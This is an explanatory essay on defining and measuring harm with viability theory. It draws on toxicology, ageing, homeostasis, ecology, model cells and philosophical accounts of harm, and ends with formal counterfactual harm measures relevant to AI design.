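Toxicologists have long needed to distinguish damage from the body's ordinary reactions to a chemical. *A path forward in the debate over health impacts* quotes a definition from the World Health Organization's programme on chemical safety. Under this definition, a change in an organism's form, functioning, growth, development, reproduction or life span is adverse if it impairs functional capacity, increases susceptibility to other influences, or causes "an impairment of the capacity to compensate for additional stress". *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/605* (2018) uses the same test in its criteria for pesticide ingredients that disrupt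 hormones.

An adaptive effect, by contrast, lets a cell or organism survive in the presence of the chemical without impaired function. Telling the two kinds of effect apart takes some knowledge of the mechanism. A liver exposed to a chemical may grow more of the membrane that carries its detoxifying enzymes. TERA's *ITER Definitions*, a toxicology glossary, counts this growth as adaptive only if the liver's processing makes the chemical less toxic.

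Toxicologists disagree about whether an adverse effect has to last. *The Human Toxome Project* describes adaptive changes in cells as reversible and adverse ones as leaving lasting effects or new susceptibilities. In *Guidance on the assessment of the biological relevance of data*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, Hardy, Benford and colleagues (2017) hold that an adverse change can be reversible. For example, an animal exposed to a chemical might stop producing sperm and might resume after the exposure ends. The WHO wording fits their view better because it doesn't require the impairment to be permanent.

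The WHO definition is broader than the viability definition in some ways. The forager was still inside its viability kernel after the thief took one unit of energy, so under the viability definition the thief did it no harm. Under the WHO definition, a chemical that used up the same reserve in an animal's body would have an adverse effect, because the animal could no longer withstand a further setback. A chemical that made a man sterile would also have an adverse effect, though it would not affect his chances of survival. The WHO definition is narrower in another way. Emptying the hiker's bottle does not immediately change her body, so it has no adverse effect under that definition until she starts to become dehydrated.

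In *Using ToxCast™ Data to Reconstruct Dynamic Cell State Trajectories*, Shah, Setzer and colleagues (2015) estimated where recovery stops in a line of human liver cells. They exposed the cells to 967 chemicals at ten concentrations for up to 72 hours. They measured ten features of the cells, such as their number and signs of DNA damage, combined these into a single measure of distance from normal, and tracked whether that distance was growing or shrinking. For 336 chemicals they found a tipping point, a concentration beyond which the cells no longer tended to recover. For 334 the cells were resilient up to the highest concentration tested, and the results for the other 297 were inconclusive. The tipping points were generally 5 to 15 times lower than the concentrations that produced any significant effect on the cells.

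That last result resembles a kernel with its edge well inside K, where the prospects of recovery change before the damage is obvious. But a kernel describes what the cells could do, and the experiment recorded only their behavior during 72 hours of continuous exposure. Cells that failed to recover might have recovered if someone had washed the chemical away.

### A control theory of ageing

The closest that biology has come to using the kernel itself for human health is a theory of ageing. Zhavoronkov and Mishra (2026), in *Control Laws in Aging and Longevity*, define a functional viability set

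V = {x : Fᵢ(x) ≥ θᵢ for every i},

where each Fᵢ measures a bodily function, such as kidney filtration or muscle force, and θᵢ is the lowest acceptable value. They also allow limits that depend on several variables at once. The acceptable share of red cells in the blood, for example, depends on altitude and sex.

V corresponds to K, except that a person can leave V and come back. A patient whose kidneys fail is outside V but alive, and a transplant may return her to it. Zhavoronkov and Mishra therefore add a recovery region, the set of states from which some safe treatment can bring the patient into V within a period T and keep her there until the period ends. They call this region the viability kernel, though they note that the classical kernel is a subset of the constraint set. Mathematically, the region is closer to a capture basin with V as the target.

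They state that V lies entirely inside the recovery region, but this does not follow from their definition. The person with the early untreatable tumour passes every functional test today, so she is in V. If she would not be in V ten years from now under any treatment, she is outside the ten-year recovery region.

On this theory, ageing is a gradual loss of the ability to steer the body safely back to good function. Biological age is the least intervention needed to restore or maintain that function safely with the treatments available. Some losses, such as the death of neurons, are nearly irreversible and create deadlines after which no available treatment can return the patient to V. Devices such as dialysis machines and insulin pumps can widen the options without repairing the organ. The recovery region therefore grows as medicine improves, and a patient who loses access to dialysis can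 fall out of it even if her body has not changed.

All of this is theoretical, and Zhavoronkov and Mishra ran no experiments on animals or people. Their worked example is a simulated mouse liver with five variables, run for 56 days. Clearing out senescent cells (old cells that no longer divide) before applying a rejuvenating treatment restored one measure of the liver's condition to 0.72, compared with 0.61 for the reverse order. That result follows largely from their choice to make the rejuvenating treatment weaker when more senescent cells are present. The deadline they plot comes from the same simulated liver. They also list twenty predictions that others could test.

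Defining K by function rather than survival makes it much more useful in medicine, but somebody then has to choose the thresholds θᵢ, and people will disagree about them. This is a harder problem for anyone who wants a definition of harm that doesn't depend on preferences. Chemistry and physics largely determine which temperatures kill, but not how much muscle force is acceptable at eighty, and Zhavoronkov and Mishra allow the thresholds to vary with age, disease and patient.

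### Distance from the set point

A simpler measure ignores the kernel and asks how far the body is from its ideal state. Keramati and Gutkin use one to explain how animals learn what to seek. Write H for the current values hᵢ of the internal variables and hᵢ* for their set points. The drive is

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),

where n and m are constants that control how steeply the drive grows, and reward is the fall in D that an action brings about. Whether human preferences in general come from bodily needs in this way is a separate question.

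If n = 4 and m = 2, an animal that is 3 units short of water, with everything else at its set point, has a drive of √(3⁴) = 9. One unit of water lowers the drive to 4, for a reward of 5. The next two units bring rewards of 3 and 1, and the animal reaches its set point. A fourth unit would overshoot it and bring a reward of −1. If the animal were also 2 units short of food, the first unit of water would bring a reward of only about 4.2, which fits the finding that one strong need can reduce the appeal of satisfying another.

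Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises its total reward also minimises its total deviation from the set point, provided that it discounts later rewards, so that they count for less. Without discounting, total reward depends only on where the animal starts and finishes. Drinking one unit at a time gives 5 + 3 + 1 = 9, and letting the deficit grow to 6 units before drinking all 6 at once gives −27 + 36 = 9. If each step's reward has 90% of the weight of the one before, drinking steadily gives about 8.5 and waiting gives 5.4.

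But discounting only makes the detour less attractive. If a deficit of 5 units is fatal, the detour kills the animal, and D doesn't represent that limit. Keramati and Gutkin argue that their learners avoid extreme states without having to experience them. But in one simulation, 100,000 agents started 30 units from the set point and took 1,500 steps each. The largest deviation any of them reached was 61 units, so at least one would have died if a deviation of 50 had been fatal.

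D also treats deviations in both directions alike, so a core temperature of 32°C gives the same drive as one of 42°C, although 42°C is generally far more dangerous. And D covers only conditions inside the body, so it does not change when the thief empties the hiker's bottle. A hiker who had learned from past thirst might expect low rewards ahead, since the theory's learning system takes in external conditions as well as internal ones. A hiker who had never been short of water would not expect this, even though she would be just as far outside the kernel.

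## Measuring how much harm was done

Leaving the viability kernel is a yes-or-no event, but injuries vary in severity. If harm means only leaving the kernel, the cyclist's broken arm is not a harm, because it heals and he stays viable throughout. Killing someone who is already terminal would not count as harm either. The robbed hiker has already left her kernel, so a murderer who shoots her an hour later would not harm her under this definition.

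The choice of period is also a problem. The period must be finite, because a mortal agent's kernel would otherwise be empty, but any finite period sets an arbitrary cutoff. With a ten-year period, a poison that cuts a woman's remaining life from fifty years to eleven does not count as harming her, while one that cuts it from eleven years to nine does.

### Survival time

One way to avoid choosing a period in advance is to measure harm by survival time, T*, the longest an agent can stay in K. The harm an event does is T* just before the event minus T* just after it.

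Suppose the forager dies of old age at step 100 however well it eats. At the start of its life, on cell 3 with energy 4, its T* is 100. If a thief then takes 2 units of energy, T* falls to 2, so the forager loses 98 steps. Killing it immediately afterwards removes the remaining 2. The total loss is 100 steps, the same as if it had been killed without being robbed first. Similarly, the thief takes decades of life from the hiker, and the murderer takes the few hours that are left.

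T* still misses some injuries. If the thief takes only 1 unit, the forager can still reach the food and live to step 100, so the loss is zero. The loss is also zero for the cyclist, whose arm healed. The worker's lung disease does count if it shortens his life even with the best medicine.

Measuring harm in time also leads to comparisons that many people would dispute. Killing a 25-year-old woman with sixty years left counts as twelve times as bad as killing an 85-year-old woman with five, though the law treats both as murder. Taking two days from a person's life counts as worse than killing a mayfly with one day left.

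Dividing each loss by the T* the victim had beforehand would make the two murders equal and the mayfly's death the greater harm. But it would also make shooting the robbed hiker slightly worse than robbing her, since the thief took nearly all the time she had and the murderer takes all that remains. Viability theory doesn't determine which version to use.

### A cell that can recover

Barandiaran and Egbert had a similar complaint about all-or-nothing limits. If crossing a boundary means death, they argue, there is no room for a failure that the organism can reverse. In the equation for their model cell, [A] is the concentration of the catalyst and [F] that of its food:

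d[A]/dt = −0.45[A]³/6 + [F][A]²/2 − [A].

The middle term is the catalyst turning food into more catalyst, the first is the reverse reaction, and the last is decay. The amount of catalyst stays constant at [A] = 0, where the cell is dead, and wherever 0.075[A]² − 0.5[F][A] + 1 = 0. When [F] is 1.4, the solutions are 1.76 and 7.57. The cell dies if [A] falls below 1.76, and a surviving cell settles at 7.57. The two solutions move closer together as food becomes scarcer and meet when [F] is about 1.095, below which no cell survives.

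Barandiaran and Egbert call a state viable if the cell will survive with the food as it is, and precarious if the cell can recover only if the food increases. Their "normative field" gives, for each precarious state, the smallest steady increase in food that would bring the cell into the viable region before it becomes terminal. The field is zero throughout the viable region. A cell with little food but plenty of catalyst needs only a small increase because it has time to spare, while a cell short of both needs a large one. One could therefore measure an injury by how much it adds to the increase the cell needs, although Barandiaran and Egbert do not propose this.

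They also don't compute Aubin's kernel, but it follows from their equation once someone specifies when the cell dies and what food it can get. Suppose it dies when [A] falls to 0.1, and it can raise [F] at once to any level up to 2.0. More food always helps this cell, so it should go straight to 2.0. At that food level, the lower balance point is [A] = 1.089. (This is close to the food threshold of 1.095 only by coincidence.) The kernel is therefore every state with [A] of at least 1.089, whatever the current food level.

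This kernel contains both viable and precarious states. For example, a cell with [F] at 1.4 and [A] at 1.5 is precarious. If the food stays at 1.4, the cell dies after about 5.1 units of time. But its catalyst falls below 1.089 after 1.5 units, so it can't be saved during the last 3.6 units, although it is still alive.

Below the edge of the kernel, T* differs between terminal states. It is 4.94 units of time at [A] = 1.0 and 2.18 at [A] = 0.5. At [A] = 1.2 the cell could survive indefinitely, because nothing in the model ages. Lowering the catalyst from 1.2 to 1.0 therefore takes away an unlimited future, and lowering it from 1.0 to 0.5 takes away a further 2.76 units.

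All this assumes that the cell can get more food immediately. Barandiaran and Egbert also consider a cell that has to swim to reach more food. The food concentration peaks at 2.0, and the cell heads straight for the peak, covering a tenth of the remaining distance per unit of time. If this cell starts with [F] at 1.4 and [A] at 1.5, the food concentration around it has risen only to about 1.57 after two units of time, when the cell is almost terminal. It dies, although a cell in the same chemical state with immediate access to food would live. Barandiaran and Egbert divide the precarious states into an adaptive region, where swimming saves the cell, and a futile region, where it cannot. An injury that slowed a cell's swimming could therefore put the cell outside its kernel without changing its chemistry.

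T* assumes that the agent takes the best available course, but real agents make mistakes. In another simulation, Barandiaran and Egbert gave cells a swimming style modelled on that of the bacterium *E. coli*, with straight runs and random turns. One cell moved slightly the wrong way, turned towards the food too late and died, while another went the wrong way twice and lived. T* measures what each cell could have done from a given state, so a wrong turn affects T* only by leaving the cell in a worse state.

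### Deciding when death happens

Calculating T* requires a threshold for death, and the one used for the cell, [A] = 0.1, was arbitrary. If the threshold is 0.05 instead, T* at [A] = 1.0 rises from 4.94 to 5.69. The edge of the kernel stays at 1.089, because a cell below it dies under either threshold.

Biologists often have no firmer basis for such limits. *Matters of Life and Death in Computational Cell Biology* (McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer, 2025) found almost no consistency in how models represent cell death. Some models of apoptosis, the process by which a cell dismantles itself, treat any lasting presence of the enzymes that carry it out as death. A model of *E. coli* under antibiotics counts the cell as dead when a hole in its wall passes a critical size. Real cells have survived events in apoptosis that biologists had taken for points of no return.

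McShaffrey and colleagues also object to judging a cell's fate only by where it would eventually settle, because the cell may break one of its limits long before then.

Errors in setting the point of death matter most for agents that are already dying. If the robbed forager could last 3 steps instead of 2, the harm done by the theft would fall from 98 to 97, but the harm done by killing it afterwards would rise by half, from 2 to 3.

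### Mapping which states survive

McShaffrey and Beer developed a way to find the boundaries at which an agent's fate changes. Because the agents in their models have no choices, survival time is how long the agent lasts. An agent dies when it reaches the edge of K while moving outwards, but survives if it touches the edge and turns back.

Their simplest example is a cell with two kinds of molecule, each of which speeds up production of the other:

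d[M₁]/dt = 1.12[M₂]³/(64 + [M₂]³) − 0.05[M₁]

d[M₂]/dt = 0.24[M₁]³/(64 + [M₁]³) − 0.05[M₂].

The constants 1.12 and 0.24 differ because the cell has more of the food for the first molecule. The cell dies if either concentration falls below 0.1, and it bursts if the two add up to more than 20.

McShaffrey and Beer simulated cells from a million starting points for up to 800 time units each. Some cells survived, some ran out of one molecule or the other, and some burst. They then looked for the boundaries between these outcomes. The equations have a stable balance point at (13.81, 4.69), where surviving cells settle, and an unstable one at (4.01, 2.41). The states that lead exactly to the unstable point form a curve, with survivors on one side and cells that run out of the second molecule on the other.

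That curve, which is a standard tool for studying such equations, does not explain the cells that burst. Without the upper limit they would have settled safely at (13.81, 4.69), but their path there takes them through a total of 20. To find where this danger begins, McShaffrey and Beer look for the point on the upper limit where the cell is moving exactly along the limit, neither in nor out. It is at (14.84, 5.16). Running the equations backwards from this point traces a curve that separates the cells that will burst from those that will just avoid it. They call such a boundary a mortality manifold. (A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, or its equivalent in more dimensions.)

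The survival time T* behaves differently at these two boundaries. Near the unstable balance point, doomed cells linger, so T* grows without limit as the starting state approaches the boundary. At the upper limit, T* changes abruptly. A cell at (15, 5) moves back inside and survives, while a cell at (14, 6) bursts at once. A small error in measuring a cell's state there could change the calculated T* from unlimited to zero.

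An ordering manifold separates causes of death. In this cell, it is the curve traced by running the equations backwards from (0.1, 0.1), where both molecules reach their lower limit at the same moment. Doomed cells on one side of the curve die because the first molecule falls to its limit, and those on the other side die because the second does. Nudging a doomed cell across the curve changes the cause of death but barely changes the time of death, so the nudge does almost no harm when harm is measured by survival time.

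McShaffrey and Beer then let the cell move along a line between two food sources, always towards the food for whichever molecule was scarcer. They simulated a million starting points at each of nine positions. The simulations showed most features of the map, but two fatal regions next to the lower limits were too thin to see. McShaffrey and Beer found these regions by calculating the mortality manifolds. Anyone who relied on the simulations alone could have recorded a push into one of them as harmless.

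### When one death causes another

The last of McShaffrey and Beer's models has two cells. Each depends on one molecule, whose concentration must stay between 0.1 and 10, and each gives off a by-product that affects the other's growth. Together they can settle at a stable point where the first cell's concentration is 7.17 and the second's is 4.71.

Both cells behave differently once they are separated. The first has no stable state alone. It starves if its concentration is below 2.49 when it loses its neighbour, and grows until it bursts if the concentration is above that. The second starves if its concentration is below 3.15, but otherwise settles safely at 8.77.

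Suppose someone kills the second cell while both are at their shared stable point. The first cell is at 7.17, so it starts to grow, and according to the model's equations it bursts about 20 units of time later. If someone kills the first cell instead, the second is at 4.71 and survives. The two acts therefore do very different amounts of harm, but an observer who checked only the attacked cell would miss the difference.

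The second cell's safety also depends on timing. If the first cell dies when the second is at 3, the second starves too. To predict which deaths will have this effect, McShaffrey and Beer start from the point where the first cell dies with the second at the survivor's threshold of 3.15, and run the two-cell equations backwards. This gives a collapse manifold, which separates the shared states that lead to one death from those that lead to two.

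This approach takes much more work for larger groups, because every combination of living agents needs its own map. Two cells have four combinations, counting the one where both are dead, and ten have 1,024. McShaffrey and Beer suggest that treating interchangeable agents as a group could reduce the work, and that even an incomplete map could show which deaths are likely to cause others.

### Survival under uncertainty

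All these models leave out chance. McShaffrey and Beer point out that with random disturbances, every state eventually leads to death, because the agent will have a long enough run of bad luck. Some starting states still give a much longer expected life than others. Early work suggests that when the disturbances are small or moderate, a mortality manifold blurs into a band across which expected lifespan changes steeply.

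Ecologists have a similar measure. *Exit time as a measure of ecological resilience*, by Arani, Carpenter and colleagues, is about systems that can tip suddenly into a contrasting state, as when rainforest turns into savanna. They compare such a system to a marble in a cup, which is easier to knock out when the cup is shallow.

For a definition of harm, the obvious change is to replace T* with the expected survival time under the best available course of action. In the Axio essay's example, someone raises a stranger's risk of death from 2% to 8%. If the risk is of immediate death and the stranger would otherwise live another fifty years, the increase shortens her expected survival time by three years. The essay already counts this as harm, and expected survival time measures the amount.

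### Margins and options

Losing one unit of energy does not change the forager's survival time, but it leaves the forager worse off because it can no longer safely rest before walking to the food. One way to measure this harm is to count the safe actions the agent has left.

*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) defines such a count for robots. Its example is a spaceship hovering above the ground, which can fire its thrusters at either of two strengths or let itself fall. In the lowest of its five positions the spaceship has crashed, and in the second-lowest it can no longer avoid crashing. In the third, only one of the three actions saves it, so that position has a safety of 1. By the same count, the theft of 1 unit lowers the forager's safety on cell 3 from 2 to 1.

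The number of safe actions can change even when the viability kernel does not. Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, compared two simulated running legs, a straight one with an ordinary spring and a jointed one that behaves like a spring of varying stiffness. At the top of each hop, the controller chose the angle at which the leg would land. Both legs could avoid falling from exactly the same states, but the jointed leg had 36% more safe combinations of state and angle. When the landing angle was subject to random error, a controller could be found that kept the straight leg running only if the error stayed within 10.75 degrees, compared with 20 degrees for the jointed leg. An injury that turned the jointed leg into the straight one would leave the kernel unchanged, but the runner would have to control its landing angle almost twice as precisely.

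A weakness of counting actions is that the total depends on how someone lists them. Splitting "rest" into "rest facing left" and "rest facing right" gives the forager one more safe action without making it any safer.

Measuring distance from the edge of the kernel avoids that problem. Heim and Spröwitz recommend choosing a running motion that is far from the edge in each direction, so that a bump in the ground is less likely to cause a fall. For the forager, the distance could be how much energy it can lose without leaving the kernel. But real states mix quantities such as temperature and blood sugar, so someone has to decide how many degrees count the same as a given change in blood sugar.

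The same distance to spare can also leave different amounts of time to act. The car heading for the cliff needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, and 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. It has 20 metres to spare if it is 30 metres from the cliff at the lower speed, or 60 metres away at the higher speed. The driver can wait 2 seconds before braking at the lower speed, but only 1 second at the higher speed.

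### The cost of recovery

The most useful scale for injuries that heal comes from the study of lakes. In *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience*, Martin (2004) sets K to be the states in which a lake is clear and the farms around it are profitable. A lake can leave K and come back, so Martin asks how much it would cost to restore. The cost is zero inside the viability kernel and infinite if no policy can bring the system back into K by the end of the chosen period. Otherwise, it is the cost of the cheapest policy that succeeds.

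The danger to the lake is phosphorus from fertiliser, which makes the water murky. Martin's model uses the equation

dP/dt = L − bP + P⁸/(1 + P⁸),

where P is the phosphorus in the water, L is the amount flowing in each year, and b is the rate at which the lake loses it. The last term is phosphorus returning from the sediment, which rises sharply when P is near 1. The lake counts as clear while P is at most 0.5, and the farms need L to be at least 0.1.

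Suppose b is 0.4 and L is already at its minimum of 0.1. If a spill raises P to 0.8, the lake is clear again after about 2.7 units of time. If the spill raises P to 0.9, phosphorus returns from the sediment faster than the lake can lose it, and the water never clears. The cost of restoration, measured by time spent outside K, is therefore about 2.7 for the smaller spill and infinite for the larger one.

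The time of crisis is the time spent outside K. It gives a sensible result for the cyclist if K includes only states in which her arm works. If her arm takes six weeks to mend, her time of crisis is six weeks, even though her survival time has not changed. If K includes every living state, as it does for T*, the time of crisis is useless as a measure because nobody who leaves K returns.

No policy can avoid a crisis from a state outside the kernel. For such states, *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021), which studies a similar lake, proposes either studying recovery, as Martin does, or redefining the problem. For an injured person, redefining the problem could mean accepting a lower standard of function, which would reduce the measured harm without any improvement in her body.

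Measuring harm by a cost other than time requires someone to set priorities. Martin tries a second cost function that allows the farms to lose money for a while so that the lake can recover sooner. This function is a weighted sum of the losses to the farms and to the lake. Giving the lake more weight leads to a deeper temporary cut in fertiliser. Martin defines resilience as the inverse of the cost after the worst expected disturbance, so two states can be equally resilient under one cost function but not under the other.

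### The same two injuries, ranked differently

Suppose the forager starts its life resting on the food with energy 4. A thief could take 3 units of its energy, or someone could carry it to cell 2 without taking any. We can measure the difficulty of restoration by the number of steps the forager needs to return to its original state.

| | Before | 3 units stolen | Carried to cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
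| Survival time, T* | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Energy it can lose and stay in the kernel | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Safe moves | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Steps to restore | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Neither event does any harm if harm is measured by survival time. The theft is worse if the measure is distance from the edge, because the robbed forager has no energy to spare. Being carried away is worse if the measure is the effort needed for restoration, since the robbed forager only has to stay on the food for one step. Being carried away is even an improvement if the measure is the number of safe moves, because the forager began at the end of the row, where it had fewer moves to choose from.

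These disagreements arise only while the forager is in the kernel. In every terminal state it has no safe moves and its cost of restoration is infinite, so a forager with 3 steps left scores the same on those two scales as one with 1 step left, even though their survival times differ.

No single scale therefore covers every case, and a combined scale would need a rate of exchange between survival time and time of crisis. Suppose a patient can choose between a treatment that paralyses her for six months before a full recovery and one that leaves her in good health but shortens her life by two years. The paralysis is the lesser harm when measured by survival time, but the greater harm when measured by time of crisis over the next ten years, if she would live past that period either way. Doctors would normally settle the matter by asking her which she prefers.

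## Attributing harm to an act

A fall in survival time measures how much an agent has lost, but not who is responsible. The forager might lose two units of energy to a thief or to an illness, or waste them by walking the wrong way. An AI meant to avoid harming others needs a rule that connects each loss to an act.

### State, surroundings and abilities

An act can make an agent unviable by changing its state, its surroundings, its abilities or its information. The thief changed the forager's state by taking 2 units of its energy.

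Suppose instead that someone adds a cell to the food's end of the row and moves the food there. A forager on cell 3 is now 4 cells from the food. If it has energy 4, it is just viable, as long as it sets off at once and never rests. If it has energy 3, it was viable before the move but will now die one cell short. Nobody touched either forager, but strictly speaking this is also a change of state, because the state includes the surroundings.

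An injury can remove viability by reducing what the agent can do. Suppose a trap damages the forager's leg, so it must rest for one step after every move. Starting on cell 3 with energy 4, it reaches cell 2 with energy 3, rests, reaches cell 1 with energy 1, and dies while resting there. The injury itself changed neither its energy nor its distance from the food. Locking someone in a room without water has the same kind of effect.

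### Lies

Lies are harder to fit into the definition. Suppose the forager is on cell 3 with energy 4 and someone falsely tells it that the food is at the other end of the row. It walks to cell 4, arrives with energy 3, and is now terminal. The lie did not change its energy, the food or its ability to walk. After hearing the lie, the forager could still have walked to the food, so it was still in the kernel and its T* was 100. It left the kernel through its own next step, so the viability definition, taken literally, does not count the lie as harm.

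One repair is to limit the agent's controls to plans it could choose with the information it has. Suppose a forager with energy 3 stands in the middle of a row of seven cells, with food at one end, three cells away. If it knows which end, it will live. If it doesn't know, no plan is sure to save it, because it has to choose the same direction in both cases. It is therefore outside a kernel that takes its knowledge into account. This version includes the agent's beliefs in its state, so a lie can move it out of the kernel. Applying it requires finding out what the agent believes, which is usually harder than measuring a physical variable such as temperature.

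Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, offer a way to measure how much survival depends on information. They wanted to define which of the information a system has about its surroundings is meaningful to it. Their method scrambles the correlations between the system and its surroundings, leaves everything else alone, and then compares how well the system lasts:

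viability value of information = V(actual) − V(scrambled),

where V measures the system's viability at some later time.

If we swap rocks between fields, they are about as intact a year later as they would have been anyway, so their information about their surroundings is worth almost nothing. The same is true of a hurricane if we move it to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air and check it after an hour. But if birds have hidden food and we move them to random places in the forest, they can't find their stores, and more of them die within the year. Often only a small part of the information matters. An animal might have 1,001 bits of information about its surroundings, but only the one bit that indicates which of two places has the food affects its survival.

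The value of information can also be negative, as it would be for a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it, or for a deceived forager. In the row of seven cells, let V be the probability that the forager survives. V is 1 with correct information and 0.5 with a scrambled belief, which is right half the time, so the correct information is worth 0.5. If a liar always sends the forager to the wrong end, V is 0. Scrambling the forager's belief would raise V to 0.5, so its information is worth −0.5.

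Kolchinsky and Wolpert use a different V, the negative of the system's entropy. Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over the system's possible states. They chose this V partly because it applies to any physical system, but they acknowledge that low entropy does not guarantee survival. They also consider using the probability of being in a viable set, but say that specifying this set is very difficult even for *E. coli*. Both versions of V describe a whole population of birds and forests, so they measure how much such birds depend on memory in general, which is not enough to establish that one lie harmed one bird.

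### What would have happened anyway

The previous measure of harm compared T* just before an event with T* just after it. Philosophers more often compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Under the counterfactual comparative account, as Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, formulates it, an event is harmful overall if the victim is better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur. (A possible world is a way things could have gone, and the closest one is the most similar to what actually happened.)

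The account is meant to be neutral about what makes someone well off, but De Villiers-Botha (2018) argues in *Harm* that it is not, because our judgements about cases rely on unstated views about well-being. Using T* at least makes our view of well-being explicit. The harm an act does to an agent is then the T* the agent would have had without the act, minus the T* it has now.

The two comparisons usually agree, because T* takes the agent's future into account. In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg describe a mother who drugs her son while he is recovering from a long illness, so that some of his symptoms become chronic. He is no worse off than he was just before she acted, so comparing his condition before and after shows no harm. But T* before the drug includes any years that a full recovery would have added, so if the chronic illness shortens his life, T* falls.

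The comparisons disagree when something else would have caused the same loss. Suppose two thieves are following the forager, which is on cell 3 with energy 4. The first takes 2 units. If she had not, the second would have taken 2 units a moment later. T* is 2 either way, so the first thief left the forager no worse off than it would have been. The second thief did nothing. By this comparison, neither thief has harmed the forager, even though it will be dead in two steps.

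If an agent is instead harmed when it actually leaves the kernel, the first thief seems responsible, because the forager was in the kernel before she stole and outside it afterwards. But that depends on how we treat the second thief when we compute the kernel. If we include her theft in the dynamics, as we would bad weather, the forager was already terminal before either theft. To hold the first thief responsible, we have to compute the kernel as if the second thief would leave the forager alone. That seems reasonable for a thief, but it would be odd for a landslide that is about to bury the food, since a kernel that ignored landslides would include agents with no way to survive.

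The counterfactual account also has trouble when someone does less harm than they otherwise would have. Suppose a single thief takes 2 units but would otherwise have taken 3. The larger theft would have left a T* of 1, so the account counts the actual theft as a benefit because it leaves the forager one more step of life. Hanna discusses a similar case, in which a man chokes a philosopher after anger management has taught him not to dismember people. Hanna proposes comparing a free act with the closest world in which the agent performs no act of that type, where the agent's most basic intention determines the type. In that world the thief steals nothing, so the harm is 98 steps. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, similarly argues that only some alternatives are relevant to whether an act is harmful.

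Hanna's rule does not help with two thieves, because the first thief does not control the second thief's choice. Hanna says the first theft in such cases is harmful in one respect but not overall. In *Bad things*, a book-length defence of the counterfactual account, Feit (2023) allows for plural harm, in which several events together harm someone although none does so alone. On this view, the first theft and the second thief's readiness to steal could together deprive the forager of 98 steps. However, *Plural harm* (2023) argues that Feit's version is fatally flawed and casts doubt on whether any version can solve the problem. Even if one succeeds, an AI that checked only whether its own act was harmful overall would find nothing wrong with committing the first theft.

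Peet and Pitcovski (2022) argue in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value* that if physical processes are random, there may be no fact about how well off someone would have been had an event not happened. On the standard approach to counterfactuals, the value of any event would then range from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. Using expected survival time avoids this problem by averaging over the possible outcomes, but it requires assigning them probabilities.

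### Bad states and harmful events

Some philosophers identify harm by bad states rather than by comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Elizabeth Harman holds that one person harms another by causing pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. Seana Shiffrin holds that a harm is a condition that clashes severely with a person's will.

Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, objects that mice can be harmed although they probably have no will for anything to clash with. Breaking an unconscious person's arm also harms her, even if the attacker then restores it. More generally, Rabenberg argues that a bad state is neither necessary nor sufficient for harm. A genius whose brain injury leaves her with average intelligence has been harmed, though average intelligence is not a bad state. A magician who replaces someone's torn-off arm with a mediocre one puts him in a new and fairly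 bad state without harming him. Rabenberg concludes that harm depends on how a state came about, and that being harmed is an event.

The viability definition also treats harm as an event, the act of pushing an agent out of the kernel, rather than the state of being outside it. A doctor who gives a terminal patient another month leaves her outside the kernel, but she was already there, so the definition correctly doesn't count this as harm. It also gives the right answer for the magician. But it wrongly excludes the genius's injury, which leaves her viable, just as it excludes the theft of 1 unit of energy from the forager.

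On Matthew Hanser's account, someone suffers harm when he loses some quantity of a basic good or is prevented from gaining it. The loss doesn't have to cross a threshold, so if spare energy is a basic good, the theft of 1 unit is a harm. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) object that this account cannot attribute a loss to a cause. For example, it would not distinguish patients whom a doctor killed from patients who died of their disease.

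An account based only on losses also has trouble with harm at the start of life. In a case from Unruh's *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm* (2024), Celia takes a medication before she becomes pregnant, and as a result her son Dylan is born with a painful condition. Dylan was never better off than he is now. Similarly, an agent that begins its life outside its kernel was never pushed out of it. Unruh's hybrid account counts someone as harmed if he is either worse off than before or badly off. A viability definition could likewise count bringing an agent into existence outside its kernel as harm.

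Johansson and Risberg propose that to harm someone is simply to affect her well-being adversely, and they deliberately leave "adversely affect" unanalysed. Their account gives natural verdicts about most of the cases, probably including the first thief. But people can apply it only if they can already recognise an adverse effect, so a programmer could not use it to work out what an AI should compute.

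### Two formal definitions

Richens and colleagues turn the counterfactual account into a formula. They compare an act with a default action, which someone has to choose. If U is utility and y is the actual outcome, the harm is

h = Σ P(y*) · max(0, U(y*) − U(y)),

where y* ranges over the outcomes the default action could have had, and P(y*) is the probability of each one given what actually happened. The "max" ensures that cases where the default would have been worse do not cancel out the harm.

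Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. 80% of patients survive under either treatment. If the default is no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody, since anyone who dies after receiving it would have died without it. Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of those it kills would have recovered untreated.

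Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, use a default level of utility, d, and compare an act with every alternative to it. They also use a broader test of causation than asking what would have happened without the act. An act causes an outcome if a different act would have changed the outcome while some other facts stayed as they actually were. The harm is then

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)),

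where o is the actual outcome and o′ is the outcome of the alternative in this test. If several alternatives pass the test, the largest value counts.

If the default is a cure, Treatment 2 harms the 20% of patients it kills. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because four-fifths of the 20% who die after receiving it would have survived Treatment 2. Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treated nobody would harm nobody, even though half of the patients would die.

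The viability definition gives a third set of numbers. If each patient can have only one treatment, the effects of the options are independent, and all the options count as available, then at least one option would save 96% of patients, who are therefore in the kernel. Nothing would save the other 4%. Since 80% survive under either treatment, each treatment takes 16% of patients out of the kernel, while treating nobody takes out 46%. Neglect is therefore harmful under this definition, as it is for Beckers and colleagues, but the definition does not distinguish between a treatment that kills people and one that fails to cure them.

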